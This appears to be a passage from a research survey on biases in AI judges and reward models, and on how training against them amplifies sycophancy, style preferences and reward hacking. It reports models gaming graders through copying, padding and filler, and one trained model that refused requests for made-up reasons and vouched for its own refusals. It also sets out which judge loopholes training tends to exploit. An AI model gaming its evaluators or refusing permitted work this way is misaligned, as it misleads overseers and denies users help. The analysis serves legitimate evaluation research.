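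Some newer judges have the same problem. In Suttle and Lillis's one-sided test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 11% and 18% of its verdicts when it read the opposing argument without its earlier verdict in the conversation, and between 55% and 66% when that verdict was included. GPT-5.1 changed fewer verdicts when its earlier one was included (6% to 11%) than when it wasn't (17% to 19%). Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, since the argument came from the user it was talking to.

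Most grading pipelines don't allow such a challenge, because each verdict comes from a fresh call and nobody replies to it. Challenges are possible when a student or developer can appeal a grade in the same conversation, when judges on a panel read one another's verdicts before voting again, or when a model sees its score and responds before the next round.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues (2026) ran 192,000 evaluations and found that including an earlier score in the judge's background information pulled the new score towards it. The judge can therefore change its score too little, and a revised answer may not get full credit for its improvements.

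Letting a judge check the facts itself does not remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two runs of a judge that could inspect a database after an AI agent had moved 200 rows of data. In both runs, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. In one, the judge had also received a false note, supposedly from an expert who had screened the work beforehand, and it still failed the agent.

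## How training on human ratings, and training against a judge, change the bias

A judge swayed by a skilled argument gets one verdict wrong, but training on thousands of verdicts can turn such errors into habits. This bias can grow or shrink both when a reward model learns from human ratings and when another model learns from the scores of a reward model or an AI judge.

### From human ratings to a reward model

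In the preference data used to train the four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, raters favoured lists more strongly than jargon. When only one answer in a pair used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%.

A reward model can turn a bias like this into a rule, because training favours any feature that helps to predict the winner. When the model can't tell which answer is correct, formatting may be its only clue. The usual training penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer that won. Predicting 50% every time gives an average penalty of 0.693. Predicting that lists win 65.5% of the time lowers it to 0.644, while using jargon's win rate in the same way lowers it only to 0.689. Training therefore encourages the model to learn the bias towards lists, but barely encourages it to learn the one towards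 jargon.

The results on matched pairs fit this. The reward models nearly always preferred the list version. They were close to neutral on jargon, as were the raters who had labelled their training data, while people recruited later mostly rejected it. Training therefore hadn't turned a slight human preference for jargon into a strong one.

The newly recruited people also chose the answer with the list about 90% of the time, far more often than the raters behind the training data did. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides formatting, and those differences dilute the preference. Suppose a list is worth 2.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to win 90% of matched pairs. If the other differences between two answers have a standard deviation of about 5 points, the answer with the list wins only about 65% of ordinary pairs. People's strong preference for lists can therefore appear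 as only a slight tilt in the data.

Averaged over the five features, the correlations of −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model roughly mean that people chose the version with the feature in about 44% of pairs and the reward model in about 68%. This conversion assumes that the two answers differ only in whether they have the feature and that their order is random. The correlation is then 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature wins. The +0.36 seems to come from one strong reward model, and across all four the share is nearer 60%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, which have opposite signs.

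The training data can't show why raters chose the answers with lists, since those answers may also have been more thorough. The collection pools several datasets, and the preference for lists might come mainly from one of them. The labels also don't explain everything a reward model prefers, because it began as a language model with its own tendencies. Retraining on counter-examples shrank the gap between machines and people, so labels can change a preference, but that doesn't establish where the preference came from.

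Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a tilt in the ratings carries over to the reward. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. If *P* is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing answer to a given correcting one, the quantity that matters is the average log-odds over all such pairs,

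$$B=E\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

With unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when *B* is above zero.

A reward model can lean towards correction even when most votes favour agreement. Suppose nine in ten possible corrections are clumsy and lose to an agreeing answer 60% of the time, while one in ten is good enough to win 99% of the time. Raters then vote for agreement 54% of the time, but *B* is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model leans slightly towards correction.

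Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with real reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on 30% to 40% of prompts, and correction did on the rest. The researchers conjecture that reward models favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but if it is right, votes from a site like Chatbot Arena should produce more sycophantic reward models than labels from paid raters who didn't write the prompts.

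### What selection does to a weak bias

A developer can use a score by generating many answers and keeping the best one, or by training the model to produce higher-scoring answers. Both magnify small biases. In the simplest case,

$$\text{score}=\text{quality}+w\times\text{style},$$

where quality and style are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The highest of *n* independent draws from that distribution is *M*ₙ on average, and *M*₁₀₀₀ is about 3.24. The best-scoring of *n* answers then has

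$$E[\text{quality}]=\frac{M_n}{\sqrt{1+w^2}},\qquad E[\text{style}]=\frac{w\,M_n}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}.$$

| Weight *w* | Share of ordinary pairs won by the more stylish answer | Quality, best of 1,000 | Style, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 3.10 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 67% | 2.78 | 1.67 |

When a judge gives style a weight of 0.3, it picks the more stylish of two answers 59% of the time, a bias many developers would overlook. Choosing the better of two answers raises style by only 0.16 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 1,000 raises it by 0.93, so the typical winner is more stylish than about 82% of the model's answers, with little loss of quality. Doubling the weight nearly doubles the increase in style and reduces quality much more than a weight of 0.3 does.

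Training can increase the share of answers with a favoured feature more than selection can. In the idealized case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the relative probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is its reward and *β* measures how hard the developer trains. If a feature earns a bonus *b* and is independent of the rest of the reward, its odds are multiplied by e^(*βb*). For example, a 54.4% preference for jargon implies a bonus of 0.18. If a model initially uses jargon in 30% of its answers, that share rises to 34% at *β* = 1, 51% at *β* = 5 and 94% at *β* = 20, even though the reward model's preference stays the same.

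Selecting answers by reward amplifies good preferences too. When Shapira and colleagues had a reward model choose the best of *N* answers, sycophancy rose with *N* on prompts where answers agreeing with the user scored higher on average, and fell on prompts where answers correcting the user did.

### One fixed judge or many raters

Now suppose raters differ in their taste for style, so that rater *j* gives it a weight *w*ⱼ. If the weights average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average score from 25 raters typically has a style weight of about 0.1 in one direction or the other. The best of 1,000 answers would then gain about 0.3 in style. A single judge with a weight of 0.5 produces a gain of about 1.45, and asking it 25 times doesn't reduce that gain, because its weight is the same every time.

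Averaging human ratings protects against bias only where raters' tastes differ. If nearly all raters like lists, averaging leaves that preference intact. An AI judge can have a consistent preference even where people disagree. Readers were split on a set of short stories, for example, while an AI judge almost always chose those from the same kind of model. Training against such a judge pushes every answer the same way. A reward model is an intermediate case. Its labels average many people's tastes, but after training it is one fixed function, and the model that learns from it can exploit errors that no rater made.

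*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) shows that even a small error by a judge can change the model trained on its verdicts. In 814 training runs, AI judges supplied the reward as models learned either to answer factual questions from memory or to say that they didn't know. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with that judge refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. The model still had the answers, because when Yue blocked "I don't know", it got 94% of them right.

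Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%, even with a grader that accepted as many answers overall as the answer key did. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal the problem. Training passed on the judges' blind spots much more readily than their knowledge, which corrected about one answer per hundred questions. A human grader could also misjudge twelve answers about former capitals, but twelve different graders would probably not all make the same mistake.

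### When the true score starts to fall

In the selection example, quality always rises, though more slowly than the score suggests. In practice, it can also fall. The classic measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized answers against a small model and checked the results with the large one.

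They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *K*, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With *d* = √*K*, the true score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{training}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where *α* and *β* depend on the reward model (and this *β* has nothing to do with training pressure). For selection, the true score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back where it started at *d* = *α*/*β*, while the small model's score keeps climbing. The best of *n* answers has *K* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The researchers chose the selection formula on data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

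Gao and colleagues point out that independent noise in the score can't explain the fall in the true score, which would rise forever under the assumptions of the selection example. Something else must go wrong at the extremes. One possibility is that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike any in its training data, and hard optimization produces such answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a curve of the same shape for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the standard. Smaller models in that study relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study gave no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

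All these measurements used a machine in place of human raters. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used real human ratings in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* and found that the early gain follows *A*√*K* + *BK*, the same form as the 2022 selection curve. When they shifted weight towards summaries that GPT-4o scored highly, the average human rating rose by 0.068 at *K* = 0.10. They checked no higher values of *K*, although choosing the better of two answers already takes *K* to about 0.19. Their result confirms that human ratings rise under very gentle selection, but they trained no model and did not test the fall under stronger selection.

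### Training on cheap stand-ins for quality

Many developers train on something simpler than a full verdict. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model found to be supported by the passages. Write *s*ₐ for the support rate of sentences the model composes itself, *s*꜀ for that of sentences it copies, and *ρ* for the share it copies. The reward is then

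$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

Copied sentences are almost always supported, so *R* rises with every sentence the model copies, even if its own writing gets no more reliable.

Training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward raised *R* from 87.1% to 98.9%. The copied share of the text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and exact-match accuracy fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. This can happen even if the checker judges every sentence correctly. With a penalty for copying, the model instead declined to answer 64.5% of the questions. A penalty for moving too far from the original model kept copying at its old level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%.

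In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the main term of one reward counted every supported claim, and training produced true but irrelevant filler. Persuasion research would have been useful here, since people are also swayed by the number of checkable claims in a conversation.

Accuracy can also collapse because a model stops giving its answer in the required format. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on a formula that rewarded surface features of legal writing, and accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072 as the reward climbed. The paper attributes the whole drop to the model filling the available space with text that the formula rewarded and never reaching the line where it should have stated its answer. The model may have known as much law as before, although its initial 0.500 was no better than chance on balanced yes-or-no questions.

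### Training directly against an AI judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, taught small judges to imitate the scores of a reference judge, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. Most of the models trained on judges that scored without reasoning first came close to the maximum of 9 under their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. This happened even though the best of these judges had agreed closely with the reference on a fixed test set before the models were trained (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.88).

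Training with judges that reasoned before scoring raised the reference judge's scores too, but reading the answers showed that the training had not succeeded. In the 100 answers the researchers inspected from one trained Llama model, the model consistently refused the request for made-up reasons and then added text vouching for its refusal. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, still preferred this model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark.

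These are appeals to the grader, found by trial and error. The hand-written appeals on maths solutions changed scores by a few per cent, whereas a search over many thousands of attempts found text that beat a capable competitor without doing the task. Liu and colleagues did not have human raters compare the answers, but someone who asks for an essay and gets a refusal is unlikely to be persuaded by a note saying the refusal was correct.

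Training against a judge doesn't always teach a model to exploit the judge's errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the model trained on an AI judge's scores stayed level with a control group trained on the exact reward. But a scoring rule that couldn't detect padding gave near-perfect rewards while the true reward drifted away from them.

One reason for such differences is that a model can only learn to exploit a flaw it happens to stumble on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the relevant quantity exposure:

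$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR},$$

where *N* is the number of answers per training step, *p̂* is how often the model already produces a given kind of worthless answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. One that makes up 0.2% and fools it 95% of the time earns about 0.5.

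In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Predicting that flaw from the judge's error rate alone worked in only 6 of the 12. All 12 cases were on hard problems, where a fake answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group.

The researchers had planted the patterns in the models, because the untouched model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers and exploited none within 300 training steps. The models were also small, and the task was checking maths answers against a key. But if the principle holds more widely, lists and long answers are riskier than unusual patterns, because models write them all the time and many judges already favour them.

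### What people think of the trained models

Few experiments have people check a model after training on machine scores. The clearest comparison is in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), where people and four AI judges compared a model's answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. The human majority preferred the trained model's answers in 50.7% of pairs and the untrained model's in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. The AI judges preferred the trained model's answers in 56.7% to 62.0% of pairs. People called more ties than the judges did, but they also favored the trained model overall. The sample was small and the raters weren't experts, so this is modest evidence that training on an automated reward can produce answers people like better.

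An AI judge and a human rater may agree less as training goes on. In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026), an AI coach learned entirely from an AI judge's scores. A trained practitioner, who didn't know the judge's verdicts, agreed with it on 62 of 80 pairs drawn from four rounds of training. The researchers explain that early answers often contained clear mistakes, which both the judge and the practitioner spotted. Once the coach stopped making them, the judge had to rely on subtler features, which a person may weigh differently.

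The judge that supplies the training reward may also supply the test score. *CogEvol* (2026) used one judge for both purposes on educational web pages. On 128 pages that people also rated, the judge's scores averaged 0.54 and people's averaged 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the judge overrated every page by the same amount, training wouldn't be affected, but the benchmark score would still be far too high.

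### One reading against a search

A human persuasion study measures how one message or conversation, written in advance or by a partner following a strategy, changes the minds of people who encounter it once. A developer can learn from it how strong a known tactic is, but not what a model will find after trying thousands of answers on the same judge and repeating whatever scored well.

An experiment on human raters comparable to training against a judge would show the same people thousands of candidate answers and train a model on their reactions until the scores stopped rising. The political persuasion experiments came closest to this when a reward model chose the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. By the selection formula, the best of 12 draws is about 1.63 standard deviations above average, half the figure for the best of 1,000, and participants still saw each conversation only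 once. Raters in the full experiment would get tired, notice the repeated tricks or change their minds about them, while a judge that scores each answer in a fresh call has no record of earlier ones.

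## Whether stronger judges and corrections reduce the bias

Training a model with a judge can turn a small bias in the judge into a large one in the model, so it matters whether developers can make judges harder to sway. According to the robustness view, they can, either by using a more capable judge or by correcting the one they have.

### More capable judges

Zhou and colleagues ran 18 machine evaluators through JudgeBiasBench, their set of tests for twelve biases. Their measure counts only the verdicts that were right before the change, so that plain mistakes don't inflate it:

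$$\text{Right verdicts lost}=\frac{\text{right before the change, wrong after it}}{\text{right before the change}}.$$

The table shows some of the results. (The reward models took only nine of the twelve tests, because they score each answer alone and so have no order to swap.)

| Evaluator | Type | Accuracy before the change | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 83.9% | 10.2% |
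| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 83.4% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small general model | 71.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Older general model | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | Small model trained to judge | 66.1% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama) | Reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% |

General models that reason before answering did best, and small models trained specifically as judges did worst. But accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Two reward models were equally accurate, yet one lost twice as many right verdicts as the other. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the more robust model's larger and cleaner preference data. Strong judges also did badly in some cases. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 12.3% of its right verdicts overall but 30.5% when the worse answer was the longer one.

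Some of these losses must be noise, since the measure doesn't subtract the verdicts a judge would change if it saw the same pair twice. The design can also miss bias against a stylistic feature. The worse answer always carried the feature, so a judge that unfairly marks down every answer with a citation would look robust.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* fixes both problems. In October 2026, it reran nine of the CALM tests on two judges from 2024 and five newer ones: two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. It added padding and citations to the better answer as well as the worse one, and it subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when the judge got the same prompt again. The table gives the remaining number of changed verdicts per 100.

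| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | The five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
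| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

The newer judges are almost unaffected by answer order. They overcorrect for padding, penalizing it so much that a good answer loses when padded. They seem to penalize citations too, since four of the five changed more verdicts when a citation was added to the better answer than to the worse one. A judge that rewarded citations would show the reverse, because the worse answer is usually the one it had rejected.

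Averaged over all the tests, GPT-4o changed 8.7 verdicts per 100 and the 2026 judges changed between 8.6 and 11.3. So two years of progress made judges more accurate but no less sensitive to these changes. On the everyday questions, accuracy rose from 65% for GPT-4o to between 72% and 80% for the newer judges, but the changes lowered the newer judges' accuracy by 3 to 6 points and GPT-4o's by only 1.

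Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. The citations were fake and some were implausible, so a judge that noticed may have been right to mark the answer down. The emotional rewrites are also harsh. One answer to an arithmetic problem about two cars becomes "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The better answers in that test had differed from the worse ones mainly in clarity, which a rewrite like this could reduce. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which suggests that some damaged the answers more than others. No human raters took part, so the study can't show how many people would have reacted the same way.

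It also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass without writing any text. They cost about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment as the 2026 judges. Most are ordinary language models that a developer has retrained for this purpose, so a decision model can be compared directly with the model it was built from. When told that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The cause might be the retraining, the format or the lack of a written explanation, but the capability of the underlying model clearly doesn't alone determine how easily the judge is swayed.

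Other experiments also gave mixed results on whether more capable models are less biased. Larger models were harder to sway with one-sided legal arguments, but size gave little protection against persuasive appeals in maths grading. Reasoning did not stop models from giving in to persuasion in the compliance tests, and across 20 models, skill at judging did not predict how much a model favoured its own output.

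The disagreement likely arises because capability helps a judge most when resisting a cue requires knowing the right answer, and less when the judge picked up a preference in training, such as a dislike of padding.

### Retraining on counter-examples

The most direct correction is to train an evaluator on many pairs in which the answer with the tempting feature is worse. When Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with their reward models, the average gap between the models' skew and people's halved, but the models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. The retrained models favoured the features at rates closer to people's, but often on different pairs.

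Zhou and colleagues went further and trained against all twelve of their biases at once. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote extra bad answers to each question, with subtle errors and a heavy dose of the feature. A reward model then learned to score the good answer *r*⁺ above the original bad answer *r*⁻ and all the dressed-up ones *r̃*ᵢ together, by minimizing

$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(r^+)/\tau}+e^{s(r^-)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s(\tilde r_i)/\tau}},$$

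where *s* is the score and *τ* sets how sharply the formula penalizes close calls. AI judges learned by trial and error, with a reward for each correct verdict.

| Evaluator | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | Right verdicts lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | Ordinary pairs only | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
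| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | With counter-examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model | Ordinary pairs only | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model | With counter-examples | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

After retraining, a small open model loses about as few right verdicts as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the retrained evaluators are five or six points more accurate on the biased pairs than on the pairs without the added features, whereas an evaluator that ignored those features would be equally accurate on both. When the features were added, about 8% of all the Qwen judge's verdicts went from right to wrong, and about 13% went from wrong to right.

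The judge probably learned to treat the features as signs of a worse answer. The tempting feature nearly always belonged to the worse answer in training, and it did in most of the tests too, so penalizing it helped the judge pick the better answer. The features still sway the judge, but in the opposite direction, much as the 2026 judges punish padding. A fair test would put the same features on the better answer.

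Training on a modest share of counter-examples seems to do little damage to ordinary judging. With one counter-example for every four ordinary pairs, the Qwen judge's agreement with the answer key stayed within three points of its level after ordinary training on three of four general benchmarks, and fell by almost four points on the other. With equal numbers of each, agreement on one benchmark fell from 61.6% to 53.2%.

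### Better prompts and several verdicts

Developers who rent a judge can't retrain it, so they can only change what they ask it and how often. *Judging the Judges* compared such strategies on 400 pairs of answers that humans had also judged. The strategies included asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the judge a rubric with five criteria, and having it judge each pair in both orders, then counting the pair as a tie if the verdicts differed.

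Combining all three corrections worked best. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per judgment. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no reliable improvement.

Although the combined prompt improved agreement, it slightly raised Claude's preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced Claude's preference to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, which is 0.14 on this scale. That sample is very small, but the corrected judges still preferred markdown much more strongly than the two people did.

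Step-by-step reasoning also made the bias towards longer answers worse. GPT-4o was neutral on padded answers at first (−0.04) but favoured them after reasoning (+0.26), and Claude went from slightly preferring the shorter answer to slightly preferring the longer one. None of the strategies reduced the preference for length in every judge.

Judging in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% on a benchmark of trick questions, where one answer is clearly better and the other only looks good. Accuracy fell because answer pairs judged correctly in one order and incorrectly in the other counted as ties. If the judge gives probabilities, the developer can instead average them across the two orders, which removes the effect of order without forcing a tie.

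Taking a vote among several answers from one judge does not reduce that judge's bias. Panels of different models can help if their biases differ, though *Judging the Judges* cites earlier work in which adding judges amplified some biases.

### A second model that checks the reasoning

People notice bias more easily in others than in themselves, and *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is also true of models. An open model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading cue: a claimed majority, an expert's endorsement, an irrelevant remark or the user's own opinion. An auditor then read the question, Qwen's reasoning and its answer, and gave a final answer without being told that there might be a bias.

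Without an audit, Qwen got 80.5% right. With GPT-4o auditing everything, it got 82.4%, a difference small enough to be noise. Choosing the auditor to suit the bias raised accuracy to 88.4%, and nearly all of the extra gain came from questions that included the user's opinion. On those questions, auditing with GPT-4o did not improve accuracy, while auditing with GLM-5 raised it from 64% to 87%.

Kimi-K2.5 was the most resistant model but not the best auditor. When the prompt claimed that a majority supported a wrong option, Kimi alone answered 87.5% of questions correctly and Qwen alone answered 83.0%. When Kimi audited Qwen, accuracy fell to 40.0%, so the audit must have replaced right answers with wrong ones on at least 43% of the questions.

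Using Kimi-K2.5 without auditing is simpler, though. It averaged 88.6% over the four cues, about the same as the best audited system, and nobody had to know which bias was present. The two figures come from overlapping but not identical sets of questions. Auditing makes most sense for a developer who is committed to a particular judge because of cost or privacy.

Wang and colleagues also tried the method on choosing between two answers after the user had stated a preference. Qwen was right 25.5% of the time. GPT-4o's audit more than doubled this to 53.0%, but random guessing would have scored 50%, and GPT-4o alone scored 58.5%.

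A developer can save money by auditing only low-confidence verdicts. Among the typed decision models, the changes reversed 30% of verdicts with under 60% confidence and 3% of those with over 90%. But emotional tone and citations on the better answer reversed even confident verdicts.

### Adjusting the score afterwards

Another approach corrects the judge's output without changing the judge. The best-known version adjusts for length. The developer fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the difference in length between the two answers, then estimates what the judge would have preferred had the lengths been equal. But longer answers are sometimes better, and this adjustment also removes credit they deserve.

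*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses human verdicts to separate the two. The judge states its confidence *f* that people will prefer the first answer. For any group of comparisons *g*, such as those where the first answer is longer, the bias is the largest average gap between that confidence and what people actually chose (*Y* = 1 if they chose the first answer), taken within bands of confidence *I*:

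$$\text{bias}_g=\max_{I}\Big|E\big[\,Y-f(X)\;\big|\;X\in g,\ f(X)\in I\,\big]\Big|.$$

Suppose a judge gives the longer answer about a 60% chance of being better in each of 1,000 comparisons, but people preferred it in only 450. The bias is about 15 points, and correcting it lowers the longer answer's chance to about 45%, so the verdict switches to the shorter answer. If people had preferred the longer answer in 600 comparisons, the judge's estimate would have matched their preferences and the verdict would stay the same.

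The method, CaLLM, looks for such gaps in many groups at once. Users don't have to list the groups, because it searches a numerical summary of the two texts for regions where the judge is consistently off. On five datasets with a 30-billion-parameter judge from Meta, it cut the typical error linked to position by 64%, to length by 60% and to the judge's own model family by 46%. The best rival methods, which included the length regression, cut these errors by 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM's accuracy in predicting human choices rose by 4.6 points on average.

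The correction needs a lot of human data. It helped most on the datasets with tens of thousands of comparisons. On the smallest dataset, which had 709, errors of about 12 to 13 points remained for position and model family. The correction is also learned from ordinary answers, and a model trained against the corrected judge may soon produce answers unlike any of them.

The more basic limit for the robustness view is that CaLLM moves the judge towards whatever people chose. If people prefer flattering answers, a perfectly corrected judge will too. The correction can make a judge err less often where people don't err, but it can't make the judge harder to sway than the people who supplied the labels.

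### Biases that nobody has named

Most corrections start from a list of known biases. Zhou and colleagues trained and tested on the same twelve biases, and Wang and colleagues must know which cue is present before they can pick an auditor. Many of the listed biases, such as deference to authority and following the majority, come from the study of people, so the lists probably include few weaknesses that only machines have.

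Training on attractive wrong answers in general doesn't seem to fill the gap. Zhou and colleagues also tried an older set of counter-examples that doesn't target particular biases. It left the Qwen judge losing 20.5% of its right verdicts, against 20.7% after training on ordinary pairs alone. (The training procedures differed, so this isn't a clean test.)

CaLLM can correct a bias that no one has named, as long as the numerical summary of the texts shows either which comparisons are affected or how the judge errs on them. Naming the bias still helps. When the researchers gave CaLLM information about which answer was longer, the remaining length-related error fell by about another third on average, and by nearly half on the three largest datasets.

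Some researchers search for new biases directly. BiasScope, from February 2026, was built for this, and *Auditing the Judge* found a preference for answers that focus on implementation, which few psychologists would have thought to look for. But *Auditing the Judge* and CaLLM both learn from disagreements between AI judges and people, so they can't find a weakness that AI judges and people share.

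### Correcting human raters

Human raters also get corrections through instructions, training, pay and quality checks. The simplest correction is to drop bad raters. In *Judging the Judges*, a third volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, and the researcher excluded those answers. An AI judge's preference for the first answer is harder to spot from a few verdicts because it is only a tendency.

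Instructions that name the feature to ignore can help people a great deal. Zhou and colleagues asked two doctoral students to check 100 of their altered pairs while ignoring the planted feature, and the students judged the originally better answer still better in 97. The students seem far more robust than any of the 18 evaluators, but they had seen the original answers, the original verdict and a definition of the bias. By contrast, Nahar and colleagues gave their participants a short introduction to logical fallacies, and a human label still raised their ratings of bad arguments.

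A fair comparison would give human raters the same training as the retrained judges, using pairs where the padded or flattering answer is the worse one. Both would then judge new pairs in which the padded or flattering answer is sometimes better. Raters or judges that had simply learned to distrust long answers would score lower on these pairs.
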